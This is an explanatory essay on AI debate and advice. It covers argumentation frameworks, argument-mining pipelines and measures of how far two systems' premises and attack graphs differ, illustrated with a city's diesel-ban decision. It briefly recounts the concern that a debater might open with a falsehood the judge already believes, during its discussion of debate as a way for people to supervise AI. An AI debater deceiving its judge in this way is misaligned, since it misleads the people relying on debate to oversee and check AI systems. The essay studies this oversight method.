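# Whether AI advisers and debaters argue from the same facts

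## What it means for AI advisers and debaters to share a factual basis

AI advisers usually support their advice with claims about the world. When two systems give opposite advice, they may disagree about those claims, or they may accept the same claims and weigh them differently. Suppose a city council asks two systems whether to ban diesel cars from the city centre. One recommends the ban because it would cut pollution. The other recommends against it because the city has too few charging stations for drivers to switch to electric cars. The first system may dispute the shortage, or it may accept the shortage but give more weight to clean air. The council needs to know which, because it can resolve a dispute about the number of charging stations by counting them, but it can't decide how much clean air is worth that way.

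An *adviser* is an AI system that gives a person an answer or a recommendation with reasons. A *debater* is an AI system that argues one side of a question before a *judge*, the person or model that decides between the debaters and usually knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems on questions too hard to judge directly. In their game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Other set-ups assign the sides. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater one of two opposing statements to defend over three rounds and forbids it to concede. Debaters can also come from different developers. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) puts models from OpenAI, Anthropic,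 DeepSeek and Mistral into the same debates on 71 motions.

### Premises, attacks and attack graphs

A *premise* is a factual statement from which an argument draws its conclusion. One argument *attacks* another if accepting the first counts against the second. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice's objection attacks the case for Bali, and Bob's reply attacks her objection by disputing its premise about timing. So far the dispute is about passports, and neither debater has raised how much the traveller cares about warm weather.

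Attacks often run in only one direction. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) describes a case in which the conclusion of one argument contradicts an assumption of another, while nothing in the second contradicts the first. Bob's reply undermines Alice's objection in this way, because her objection assumes that passports are slow, while "Bali is out" is no evidence about how fast the passport office works.

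An *attack graph* is a set of arguments together with the attacks between them, drawn as points with arrows running from attacker to target. The literature calls it an abstract argumentation framework. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines it as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR. Dung deliberately left out the internal structure of arguments. This makes graphs easy to compare, but it also leaves out the premises, so two systems can produce identical graphs while relying on different facts.

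Dung also defined when someone can accept a set of arguments together. The set must be *admissible*, which means that it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.

*Solving Set Optimization Problems by Cardinality Optimization via Weak Constraints* (2016) gives a medical example in which one fact changes which treatments are defensible. A patient has high blood pressure. Argument a is for diuretics and argument b is for beta-blockers. Only one treatment is possible, so a and b attack each other. Argument c is that the patient has emphysema, which rules out beta-blockers, so c attacks b. With all three arguments, {a, c} is admissible and no admissible set contains b, because no argument attacks c. Without c, {a} and {b} are both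 admissible. An adviser that has not seen the emphysema diagnosis can therefore recommend beta-blockers without making a reasoning error or caring less about the patient's health.

### A city decides about diesel cars

The diesel question at the start comes from *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017), which works through it with seven arguments.

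| | Argument | Attacks | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban diesel cars from the inner centre to reduce pollution | none | environment |
| B | Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford to replace their vehicles | A | social fairness |
| C | The city can help artisans financially | B | social fairness |
| D | Diesel has few alternatives, because charging stations are scarce | A | infrastructure |
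| E | The city can build more charging stations | D | infrastructure |
| F | In a financial crisis the city should not take on extra spending | C, E, G | economic viability |
| G | Health and climate matter so much that the city must spend what is needed | F | environment |

Two opposite positions can be defended. The first, {A, C, E, G}, supports the ban, and its members don't attack one another. B and D attack A, but C attacks B and E attacks D. F attacks C, E and G, but G attacks F. The second position, {B, D, F}, rejects the ban. C attacks B, E attacks D and G attacks F, but F attacks all three in return. The outcome depends on the mutual attack between F and G, because the measures the ban needs can be paid for if G is accepted but not if F is. The graph alone gives no reason to prefer either position.

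The last column of the table can supply one. A *value* is a good that an argument promotes, such as health or fairness, and different parties may rank values differently. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* uses values to distinguish attacking an argument from defeating it. An attack fails for anyone who ranks the target's value strictly above the attacker's. Airiau and colleagues imagine a councillor who ranks environment and infrastructure equally, above the other two values. For her, three attacks fail: B on A, F on E, and F on G. That leaves D as the only attacker of A. E defeats D and nothing defeats E, so she should support the ban. A second councillor might put economic viability first and rank the other three values equally. For him, only G's attack on F fails. F therefore stands, C and E are defeated, and the objections B and D defeat the ban, even though the two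 councillors can agree on every fact in the table.

This applies to an AI system even if it doesn't care about anything. Its ranking is the order of goods its recommendation implies, and that order may come from training or from the user's instructions.

### Four kinds of agreement

Two systems can agree on premises, on attacks, on values and on the final answer, and none of these guarantees the others.

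Argument F rests on the premise that the city is in a financial crisis. A system that assumes the city's finances are sound would reject F, leaving nothing to attack C or E. C and E then defeat B and D, so the case for the ban succeeds. A dispute that seems to be between thrift and public health can therefore depend on the state of the city's finances.

Two systems can agree on premises and still disagree about which arguments attack which. Both may accept that charging stations are scarce and that the city can build more, yet one may deny that E attacks D, because construction takes years and the ban would start next month. Without the arrow from E to D, no argument attacks D, and the case for the ban fails unless somebody ranks the environment above infrastructure, which would cancel D's attack on A.

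A missing argument is harder to interpret than a missing arrow. Airiau and colleagues say the most natural explanation is that the party is unaware of the argument, but they allow that a party may also leave one out because it touches a taboo value or seems irrelevant. An adviser that gives three reasons in a short answer may well accept a fourth if someone offers it, so silence about E is weak evidence that a system rejects E.

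A single argument can also mix facts and values. B combines a factual claim about prices and incomes, that artisans cannot afford new vehicles, with a value judgment, that they deserve special protection. Two systems may both reject B, one because it disputes the factual claim and the other because it disputes the value judgment.

Agreement on the final answer is the easiest kind to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of the other three. Two advisers might both recommend diuretics for the patient with high blood pressure. The first does so because of the patient's emphysema. The second has no record of emphysema and recommends diuretics because it believes they are cheaper. The patient hears the same recommendation from both. If the pharmacy then offers beta-blockers at a lower price, the second adviser has reason to switch, while the first still has reason to warn against them.

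Two AI advisers could accept the same facts and still give opposite recommendations. Bench-Capon describes two people who dispute whether to raise income tax. One favours the rise because it promotes equality, and the other opposes it because enterprise deserves its reward. Each may accept that the other's argument is good, and they disagree only about which aim should take priority. Better information would not necessarily resolve such a disagreement. Airiau and colleagues quote the philosopher John Searle as saying that perfectly rational agents with perfect information will still disagree, because their values and interests differ.

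Two systems have a *shared factual basis* when they accept the same premises and the same underlying attacks, so that what still divides them is how they rank values. The condition asks for agreement of the first two kinds only. It is compatible with opposite recommendations, and identical recommendations do not establish it. The word "underlying" is there because of the two councillors: after each has discarded the attacks that fail by her or his own ranking, they are left with different graphs, though both started from the same one. (Whether several observed graphs could have come from a single original is a question with a formal test.)

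A system's arguments are also an imperfect guide to what it accepts. A debater told never to concede will defend its statement even if the same model would reject it as an adviser. Even without assigned sides, instructions about tone change how much agreement models express. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the make-up of the committee, 70.7 to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, against 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet members' first and last positions were the same option in over 90% of comparisons in every configuration. Because the questions asked for opinions, the experiment did not measure agreement on premises, but it does give a reason to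 distrust tone as a sign of how far apart systems are.

### Agreement is not truth

A shared premise can be false, because the definition of a shared factual basis doesn't require the facts to be right. Dung's definitions don't require this either, so an argument can belong to an admissible set because nobody has put forward the argument that would defeat it.

The simplest theory of debate assumes that both debaters share a true factual basis. In the model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), each debate begins when a state of the world is drawn at random and shown to both debaters. Kovařík and Carey list debaters who receive only imperfect observations as an extension of the model, and note that it matters especially for questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant to visit. Real systems get their information about the world from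 training data and the documents they are given, so whether they share a factual basis and whether it is accurate are separate empirical questions.

Experiments show that debate can make AI agents agree more often without making them more accurate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debating agents with agents that did not communicate. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, debate raised the rate of unanimity by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and by 34 on public policy. Compared with a simple vote, debate improved accuracy mainly on disciplinary reasoning (by 15 points), and elsewhere it had no effect or reduced accuracy. Wrong majorities also tended to become entrenched, most of all on questions about deception. Results from one small model can't establish how often debate increases agreement without improving accuracy among systems from different developers.

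A shared factual basis is useful to a user or a judge because it narrows the dispute, but it is also somewhat dangerous. If two advisers accept the same seven arguments and the same attacks, the council can stop commissioning studies and decide whether it cares more about its budget or its air, which is the council's decision anyway. The benefit depends on the judge accepting the shared premises too. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. If the opponent's rebuttal rests on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, the debaters' agreement does nothing to persuade the judge.

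If both debaters make the same mistake, neither will object to it. Debate exposes errors when one side has both the missing fact and a reason to use it. In the holiday example, the traveller learns about expedited passports only because Bob knows about them. If neither debater had known, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska, though neither debater would have lied. The same can happen in the diesel case. Suppose the city has built plenty of charging stations, but both systems rely on a count from before then. One argues that the city should pay for more and the other that it cannot afford to. Both argue competently, but neither questions the count, so the council doesn't hear that the city already has the stations.

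## Extracting premises and attacks from what the models say

We can't tell that two systems rely on the same outdated count of charging stations until we find that count in their answers. Advisers and debaters write prose, which doesn't list its premises or mark how its arguments relate. Comparing two systems therefore takes four steps: ask both the same question, split each answer into arguments and premises, decide which arguments from the two answers are the same, and label each pair of arguments as attack, support or neither. Researchers call most of this work *argument mining*. Each step can make the systems look more or less alike than they are.

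### Asking the question and splitting the answer

The wording of the prompt affects which arguments a model gives. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked three small models for arguments about the same factual claims, but adapted the prompt to each model. They told Llama and Phi to decide whether the claim was likely to be true and then give mostly arguments for that verdict. They told Mistral to consider both sides. This suited their purpose of combining the arguments to judge the claims. But anyone comparing the three models' arguments might find Mistral's more even-handed and wrongly attribute that to the model rather than the prompt.

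Even when models receive identical prompts, comparing their answers can mislead, because each answer contains only some of what the model could have said. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, had two Claude models summarise the same European Parliament debates, then extracted the arguments for and against each proposal from the summaries. For a proposal to continue a programme of regulatory reform, the summary by Sonnet, the larger model, yielded six attacks, and the summary by Haiku yielded only one of those six. Both models had the same transcript, and Haiku omitted the other five attacks rather than rejecting them, so it would be wrong to count them as disagreements. A prompt that allows only three arguments can cause the opposite error, false agreement, because two systems may both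 give the three best-known arguments and leave out the ones on which they differ.

The next step is to split the answer into statements. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues built a pipeline for this in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026). A language model first lists the statements that contribute to the argument, merges those that paraphrase each other, and rewrites the rest so that each makes sense alone. It then picks the main conclusion, looks for statements that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each statement it finds. Optional stages add unstated premises and remove redundant links.

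The pipeline found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time on 42 short textbook arguments. It was less good at finding the individual statements, with an F1 score of 75.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of the correct items that it finds. The pipeline often kept as one statement what the textbook had split into two, although the meaning was the same. If an extractor does this to one adviser's answer but not the other's, the advisers will seem to use different numbers of premises.

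Longer texts were much harder. On student essays, the F1 score for finding statements fell to 33.0, and the score for finding which statements were connected was 0.41 out of 100. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the statements that human annotators had marked, the score for connections rose to 22.9. On medical abstracts, supplying the statements raised it from 20.8 to 51.5. Most of the errors began with splitting the text into statements, although these tests counted a statement as found only if it matched the annotators' text exactly, which is stricter than comparing meanings requires.

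Filling in unstated premises can make two advisers appear to agree when they don't. In one of the textbook arguments, a teacher will have to pass every student because students who fail would drop out and the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The pipeline added that the college would act to prevent failures and that the teacher would have to obey. Both premises are plausible, but they came from the extractor. If one extractor fills the gaps in two advisers' answers, it may attribute the same premise to both, even though neither stated it and one would reject it.

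### Deciding which arguments are the same

One adviser might write "the city has too few charging stations" and another "most drivers would have nowhere nearby to plug in an electric car". In a debate about diesel cars these are nearly the same premise, but they share almost no words, so a matcher may separate them and report a disagreement. A matcher may also merge "the city has enough charging stations for its electric cars" with "the city has enough charging stations to replace its diesel cars" because the wording is so close. Only the second premise defeats the argument that diesel has few alternatives, since the first could be true of a city with very few electric cars.

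Ng and colleagues' matcher uses a small language model to turn each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It merges two arguments if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false agreement but produces more false disagreement. In the charging-station examples, the pair that should stay apart may well score higher than the pair that should merge, in which case no threshold would handle both correctly.

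A stricter test would merge two premises only if each implies the other. That would keep the second pair separate but might also separate the first, since a city can have too few stations overall while most drivers live near one. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing their graphs only on the proposals under debate, which are the same in every graph. They left the matching of speakers' arguments to future work.

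### Labelling attacks and supports

Labellers who define attack differently can draw different graphs of the same exchange. In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, Kotonya and Toni (2024) say that one argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the other's premises, and supports it if its conclusion implies one of these. Pirozelli and colleagues also count attacks on the step from premise to conclusion. In their example, someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, and someone else replies that the sprinkler ran overnight. The reply contradicts neither the wet lawn nor the rain, so it isn't an attack under Kotonya and Toni's definition. Pirozelli and colleagues count it as one because it removes the reason to infer rain.

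Even a single definition can allow more than one graph of the same arguments. Kotonya and Toni give three arguments against the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House: the country has no king, the White House is the president's residence, and the head of state is a president. In one of their graphs, the third argument supports the second, and there are no other links. In another, the first and second also support each other, because both conclude that the claim is false. Kotonya and Toni accept both graphs, so a difference like this between two systems' graphs would not be evidence that the systems disagree.

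Language models did well in earlier work at labelling whether one argument attacks or supports another. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, found that prompted Llama-2 and Mistral models outperformed the best earlier method, which used the smaller language model RoBERTa. Faugier, Armetta and colleagues (2024), in *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models*, then trained a Mistral model that reached an F1 of 90.6 on argument pairs from the debate site Kialo. But Kialo's users had already linked every pair, so the model only had to choose between attack and support. Someone comparing two advisers' answers would also have to work out which arguments are related.

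Scores are lower when "neither" is an option. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested Gemini 2.5 models on 2,407 pairs from student essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.69 for "neither" and 0.64 for support, but only 0.41 for attack. The best attack score, 0.43, came from having models debate only the 14% of pairs whose initial label was uncertain. Debating every pair lowered the score to 0.38. The test contained only 42 attacks, so these small differences between methods mean little. However, attack was the weakest category for every method.

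Cunningham and colleagues tested models on 481 pairs from parliamentary debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human labels on 74% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68% and Qwen3 30B on 64%. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight argument datasets matched 21%, worse than guessing at random among three labels. The human annotators, who knew EU politics, agreed with each other on 76.6% of pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Sonnet therefore agreed with the human labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The stronger models released since then can't remove the ambiguity that divided the annotators.

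The highest recent scores come from an easier task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a text argues for or against a thesis, which doesn't require relating one argument to another. GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on Args.me, which is drawn from debate sites and has no neutral category, and 78.0% of the time on UKP, which has one. The most common error on UKP was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. In an attack graph, that error would add incorrect arrows.

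The labelling method can also change whether a graph contains more attacks or supports. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two methods on the same debates. One asks a language model for the relation, and the other also uses the model's probabilities for each possible label. The first method labelled 32.6% of possible relations as attacks and 45.6% as supports, while the second labelled 45.6% as attacks and 34.7% as supports. With the first method, 17.8% of the attacks were on arguments by the same author, compared with 7.2% with the second. The paper attributes clear cases of these self-attacks to the first method's reliance on surface wording, though some people do contradict themselves.

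These accuracy figures all compare models with human labels, so we can infer little from them about how often two models agree with each other. On Cunningham and colleagues' pairs, Sonnet was 74% accurate and Haiku 68%, so the two could have given identical labels on anywhere from 42% to 94% of pairs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Agreement between two models would also be weak evidence that both are right, since Pietroń and colleagues found that many models make the same types of error, such as missing implicit criticism.

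Even a small error rate can produce several wrong labels across a graph. The seven diesel arguments form 42 ordered pairs, of which only eight are attacks. A labeller that is right 74% of the time would get about 11 of the 42 labels wrong. A single wrong label can change the result, as the missing arrow between the two charging-station arguments did in the diesel case.

### How MArgE combines arguments from several models

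MArgE is an example of a complete pipeline and shows how much can depend on matching. It builds on argumentative language models (ArgLLMs), a method by Freedman and colleagues in which a single model judges whether a claim is true. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and can do the same for each of those arguments. It then scores every argument, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. A reader can inspect every argument and score. MArgE extends this method to several models in four steps.

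1. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini each write up to three arguments about the claim, and mark each as agreeing or disagreeing with it. An optional second layer adds up to three arguments about each of these. Each argument must be a single sentence of under 30 words, so there is no prose to split.
2. MArgE joins the three trees under the shared claim. It either keeps every argument or merges similar ones by their embeddings.
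3. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each argument with one of seven labels, which correspond to scores from 0.05 ("uncertain") to 0.95 ("certain"). The claim itself either starts at 0.5 or gets its own rating from GPT-4o-mini.
4. A formula called DF-QuAD updates the scores from the outermost arguments inwards. If the claim ends at 0.5 or above, MArgE predicts that it is true.

The formula first combines the strengths of the supporters and, separately, those of the attackers. Two strengths *v*₁ and *v*₂ combine to *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂, and each further strength is combined with the result in the same way. Let *s* be the joint strength of the supporters, *a* that of the attackers, and *b* the starting score of the claim. If *s* is greater than *a*, the final score is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).

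Counting a paraphrase as a second argument can reverse a verdict even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the claim that a city has enough charging stations starts with a score of 0.5. The supporting arguments, from two different models, are that most car parks have chargers and that drivers can charge in most car parks. A third model's output contains the objection that the chargers have long queues. Each supporting argument scores 0.50, and the objection scores 0.65. If MArgE keeps both supporting arguments, their joint strength is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, for a verdict of "true". If MArgE merges them into one argument with a score of 0.50, the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425, for a verdict of "false".

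Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on three sets of 500 claims, which cover common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medicine (MedClaim). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with one layer of arguments.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single small model | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
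| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of three separate trees, claim starts at 0.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Majority vote of three separate trees, GPT-4o-mini rates claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini rates claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Joining the trees worked better than taking a vote across three separate trees, on all three sets and with both ways of scoring the claim. Compared with simpler methods, MArgE had the best result only on StrategyClaim when the claim started at 0.5. Having GPT-4o-mini rate the claim instead raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, so much of MArgE's success comes from that model's own rating. On medical claims, MArgE did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, even with a second layer of arguments, which brought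 it to 73.3%.

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with debates between two of the small models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With two layers, MArgE beat every debate set-up on StrategyClaim and MedClaim, and scored slightly below the best one on TruthfulClaim. The debate results depended heavily on the models' roles. For example, Llama and Phi scored between 59.4% and 84.2% on TruthfulClaim, depending on which model started and which defended the correct answer.

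Merging similar arguments lowered MArgE's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, so reversals like the one in the charging-station example must be rare or must cancel out. But a matcher can be wrong about many pairs without changing many verdicts, so the small drop is less reassuring about whether the matcher can tell which premises models share.

### The question changes the graph

An attack graph also depends on what the user asked. In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) built a memory system in which three instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 record the same events with different goals: relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning. They tested it on eight observations about a business client, including a 15% discount and an audit that criticised the discount. Each instance stored only what mattered for its goal, so the relationship instance recorded the discount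 as a sign of trust and skipped the audit. For each query, every instance proposed an interpretation and could attack the others' as misleading for that query.

The system then kept the proposals that had no attackers, added any whose attackers were all attacked by proposals already kept, and repeated the second step until no more qualified.

| Query | Attacks | Surviving proposals |
|---|---|---|
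| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| Should the team offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance |
| What is the current risk exposure? | 3 | risk |
| How should the team prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none |

Three proposals allow six possible attacks, so the same perspectives went from no conflict to complete conflict. Their stored records were the same for all four queries. On risk exposure, the risk instance attacked the finance instance, arguing that lost margin measures financial performance and not risk. It didn't dispute the size of the loss. This kind of arrow records a dispute about relevance, and someone who reads it as a factual disagreement will underestimate how much the two instances share.

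Two advisers' graphs are therefore comparable only if both answered exactly the same question with the same background information. The experiment is a small demonstration, and Sadowski and Chudziak do not claim that their system outperforms others. They also report only one graph per query, so it is unknown how much the number of attacks would vary if they repeated a query.

### Running the same model twice

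Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one model can give different arguments each time it answers the same question. Any comparison between models therefore needs a control, which means running the same model at least twice on the same question, extracting the arguments in the same way, and counting the differences. A difference between two models means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of one model. For example, if two runs of adviser A differ on four arguments out of ten, and A and B differ on five, the difference between A and B may be only random variation. If two runs of A differ on only one argument, the same five differences are much better evidence of a real disagreement.

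Single labels can be stable. Pietroń and colleagues ran every model except GPT-5.2 three times on identical prompts, and for models with more than 8 billion parameters, kappa between the runs was typically above 0.8. But a graph depends on many labels. If each of the 42 labels in the diesel graph came out the same 95% of the time, independently of the others, a second run would reproduce the whole graph only about 12% of the time. Pirozelli and colleagues, whose pipeline also has to find the statements, found that the graphs varied considerably between runs. MArgE's accuracy had a standard deviation of no more than about two percentage points over three runs, but its arguments may still have differed, because two runs can reach the same verdict with different arguments.

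The extractor is usually a language model too, so it needs its own control. Running it twice on the same saved answer shows how many differences come from extraction alone. Rewording its prompt also helps. Pietroń and colleagues found that taking a vote over four wordings of a prompt raised accuracy on UKP by about four points, which could happen only if the wordings sometimes produced different labels.

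Repeated runs reveal only random errors. If a matcher always merges "enough charging stations for its electric cars" with "enough charging stations to replace its diesel cars", the false agreement will appear in every run. To catch such errors, people have to check a sample of the merges and arrows by hand. Even then, some of the arrows will remain in dispute, as they did for Cunningham and colleagues' annotators on almost a quarter of the pairs.

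## Measuring how much two systems disagree

Once the merges and arrows have passed inspection, a researcher can compare two systems on their premises, their attack graphs and their answers. Each comparison needs its own measure, and two systems can appear similar on one measure but very different on another.

### Premises

A simple measure of overlap is the number of premises that both systems give, divided by the number that at least one of them gives. Suppose one adviser gives five premises about the diesel ban, another gives four, and the matcher finds three matching pairs. Together they give six different premises, so their overlap is 3/6 = 0.5.

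Short answers lower the overlap score. If one adviser gives ten premises and another gives three of the same ten, their overlap is 0.3. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes an alternative distance for sets. It counts the unshared items on each side and divides the larger count by the size of the larger set. Here that gives 7/10 = 0.7, the same as one minus the overlap. If the second adviser also gives ten premises and still shares only three, the alternative stays at 0.7, while the overlap falls to 3/17, or 0.18. Overlap is the better choice for advisers because it drops when both sides have premises of their own. The number of unshared premises on each side is clearer still, since seven on one side and none on the other may just mean that one answer was shorter.

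Overlap also does not distinguish a contradiction from a change of topic. If one system says that charging stations are scarce, overlap counts two unshared premises whether the other says that they are plentiful or that diesel fumes cause asthma. A researcher who can still question the systems can separate these cases by asking each system whether it accepts, rejects or is unsure about each premise on the combined list.

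### Attack graphs

The *edit distance* between two graphs with the same arguments is the number of attacks that someone would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. Take four of the diesel arguments: A (ban diesel cars), D (charging stations are scarce), E (the city can build more) and F (the city should avoid extra spending in a financial crisis). Three advisers might connect them as follows.

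| | Attacks | Is the ban accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser | D on A, E on D, F on E | no |
| Second adviser | D on A, E on D | yes |
| Third adviser | E on D, F on E | yes |

The second adviser leaves out the attack from F on E because it expects a private company to pay for the new stations. It is at a distance of 1 from the first adviser, but they make opposite recommendations. The first recommends against the ban because F defeats E, which leaves D to defeat the ban. The second recommends the ban because E stands and defeats D. The third adviser thinks that people can reach the centre by tram, so it doesn't count the shortage of charging stations as an objection to the ban. It is at a distance of 2 from the second adviser and also recommends the ban.

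A small distance therefore does not guarantee similar conclusions. To compare conclusions, a researcher can label each argument in each graph as accepted, rejected or undecided, and measure the distance between the labellings, as Booth and Podlaszewski do in their work on combining opinions. The first two advisers differ on only one attack, but on the labels of three of the four arguments (A, D and E).

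The edit distance doesn't separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The two councillors in the diesel example can agree on every fact, but the distance between their graphs is 4, because one discards three attacks and the other discards a fourth. Checking whether both graphs could come from the same set of facts requires a separate test.

A distance of 4 is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the graphs. The councillors' graphs match on 38 of the 42 ordered pairs of arguments, or 90%, but this is partly because most pairs of arguments don't attack each other in any graph. If two people each placed eight attacks at random, their graphs would match on about 69% of the pairs. Overlap between the attacks themselves is more informative. The councillors share four of the eight attacks that at least one of them keeps, an overlap of 0.5.

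### Arguments that only one system mentions

Two advisers rarely mention exactly the same arguments, so a researcher has to decide how to interpret an argument that only one of them mentions. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, avoid this problem by assuming that all parties agree on the set of arguments and on the value behind each, though they acknowledge that in many disputes the parties don't agree on these.

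Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, give each ordered pair of arguments one of three statuses: attack, non-attack or ignorance. They record non-attack when a party mentions both arguments but draws no arrow between them, because they take the missing arrow as a judgment that there is no attack. They record ignorance when the party doesn't know whether there is an attack, for instance because it has never considered one of the arguments.

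They take a missing arrow seriously because of the problem of *merging*, which means combining several parties' graphs into one that represents the group. The easiest method, keeping every attack that anyone draws, would put an attack in the group's graph even if only one person saw it and 999 others had considered the same two arguments and seen none.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues extend the edit distance to graphs where each pair of arguments is an attack, a non-attack or unknown. A pair adds 0 to the distance if it has the same status in both graphs, 1 if it is an attack in one and a non-attack in the other, and 0.5 if it is unknown in exactly one.

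The result depends heavily on how the researcher fills the gaps. Suppose the first adviser's graph stays the same, but the second adviser never mentions the financial crisis, so its graph contains only A, D and E, with D attacking A and E attacking D.

| Treatment of F | Distance |
|---|---|
| Leave F out of the comparison | 0 |
| Treat F as present in the second graph, with no attacks | 1 |
| Treat the second adviser as ignorant of every pair that includes F | 3.5 |
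| Assume that the second adviser would accept the first adviser's view of F | 0 |

The distance of 3.5 comes from seven ordered pairs, including F with itself, at 0.5 each. The first adviser sees an attack in only one of the seven, so most of the distance comes from attacks that nobody has claimed.

The last treatment follows Coste-Marquis and colleagues' consensual expansion. When a party lacks an argument, this method fills in an attack or non-attack if all the parties who know both arguments agree about it, and marks the pair as unknown if they disagree. This is reasonable for a group whose members trust each other and want a common view. But it is a circular way to measure agreement between two systems, because it copies each system's opinions into the other's graph and then counts the copies as agreement.

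Reporting both the distance on the shared arguments and the number of arguments that only one system mentioned is safer. In this example, the distance is 0 and there is one unshared argument, which might be the source of the opposite recommendations. If the researcher can ask the second adviser about F, its answer will be more useful than any of the four treatments.

### Uncertain attacks

Sometimes the size of the difference between two graphs matters less than whether it affects the conclusion. *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, studies graphs in which some arguments and attacks are marked as uncertain. Each way of including or excluding the uncertain items gives an ordinary graph, called a *completion*. A conclusion is possible if it holds in at least one completion, and necessary if it holds in all of them.

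Two advisers' graphs can be combined in this way by keeping every argument and attack that either gives, and marking as uncertain whatever only one of them gives. Suppose two advisers accept all seven diesel arguments and agree about every attack except the one from F (avoid extra spending) on G (spend what is needed on pollution). There are then two completions. If F attacks G, a position for the ban and a position against it are both defensible. If F doesn't attack G, only the position for the ban is. The council can conclude that the ban is defensible whichever adviser is right, but not that it is the only defensible choice, because that holds only if F doesn't attack G.

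If the advisers also disagree about whether G attacks F, there are four completions. In the two without that attack, no argument defeats F, so the city has no money for its plans and the ban fails. The council would then have good reason to look into whether G attacks F before deciding.

The same method can handle doubtful labels from the extraction stage. If annotators disagree about whether one argument attacks another, the researcher can mark that attack as uncertain, and any necessary conclusion will then hold whichever annotators were right. The number of completions doubles with each uncertain attack, so ten uncertain attacks produce 1,024 completions. Baumeister and colleagues developed algorithms that use logic solvers for the harder cases.

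But an incomplete graph doesn't record who believed what. It marks an attack as uncertain in the same way whether the second adviser rejected the attack or had never heard of the arguments involved. So although incomplete graphs are useful for testing a conclusion, they can't replace a measure of disagreement.

### Answers

Answers are much easier to compare, especially on multiple-choice tests, where nobody has to extract or match anything. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 four-option questions right.

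| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Model 1 wrong** | 10 | 10 (6 with the same wrong answer) |

Depending on the measure, these 100 pairs of answers can produce a score as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.76.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76/100 | 0.76 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa, if both models choose each letter equally often | (0.76 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) | 0.68 |
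| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.38 |
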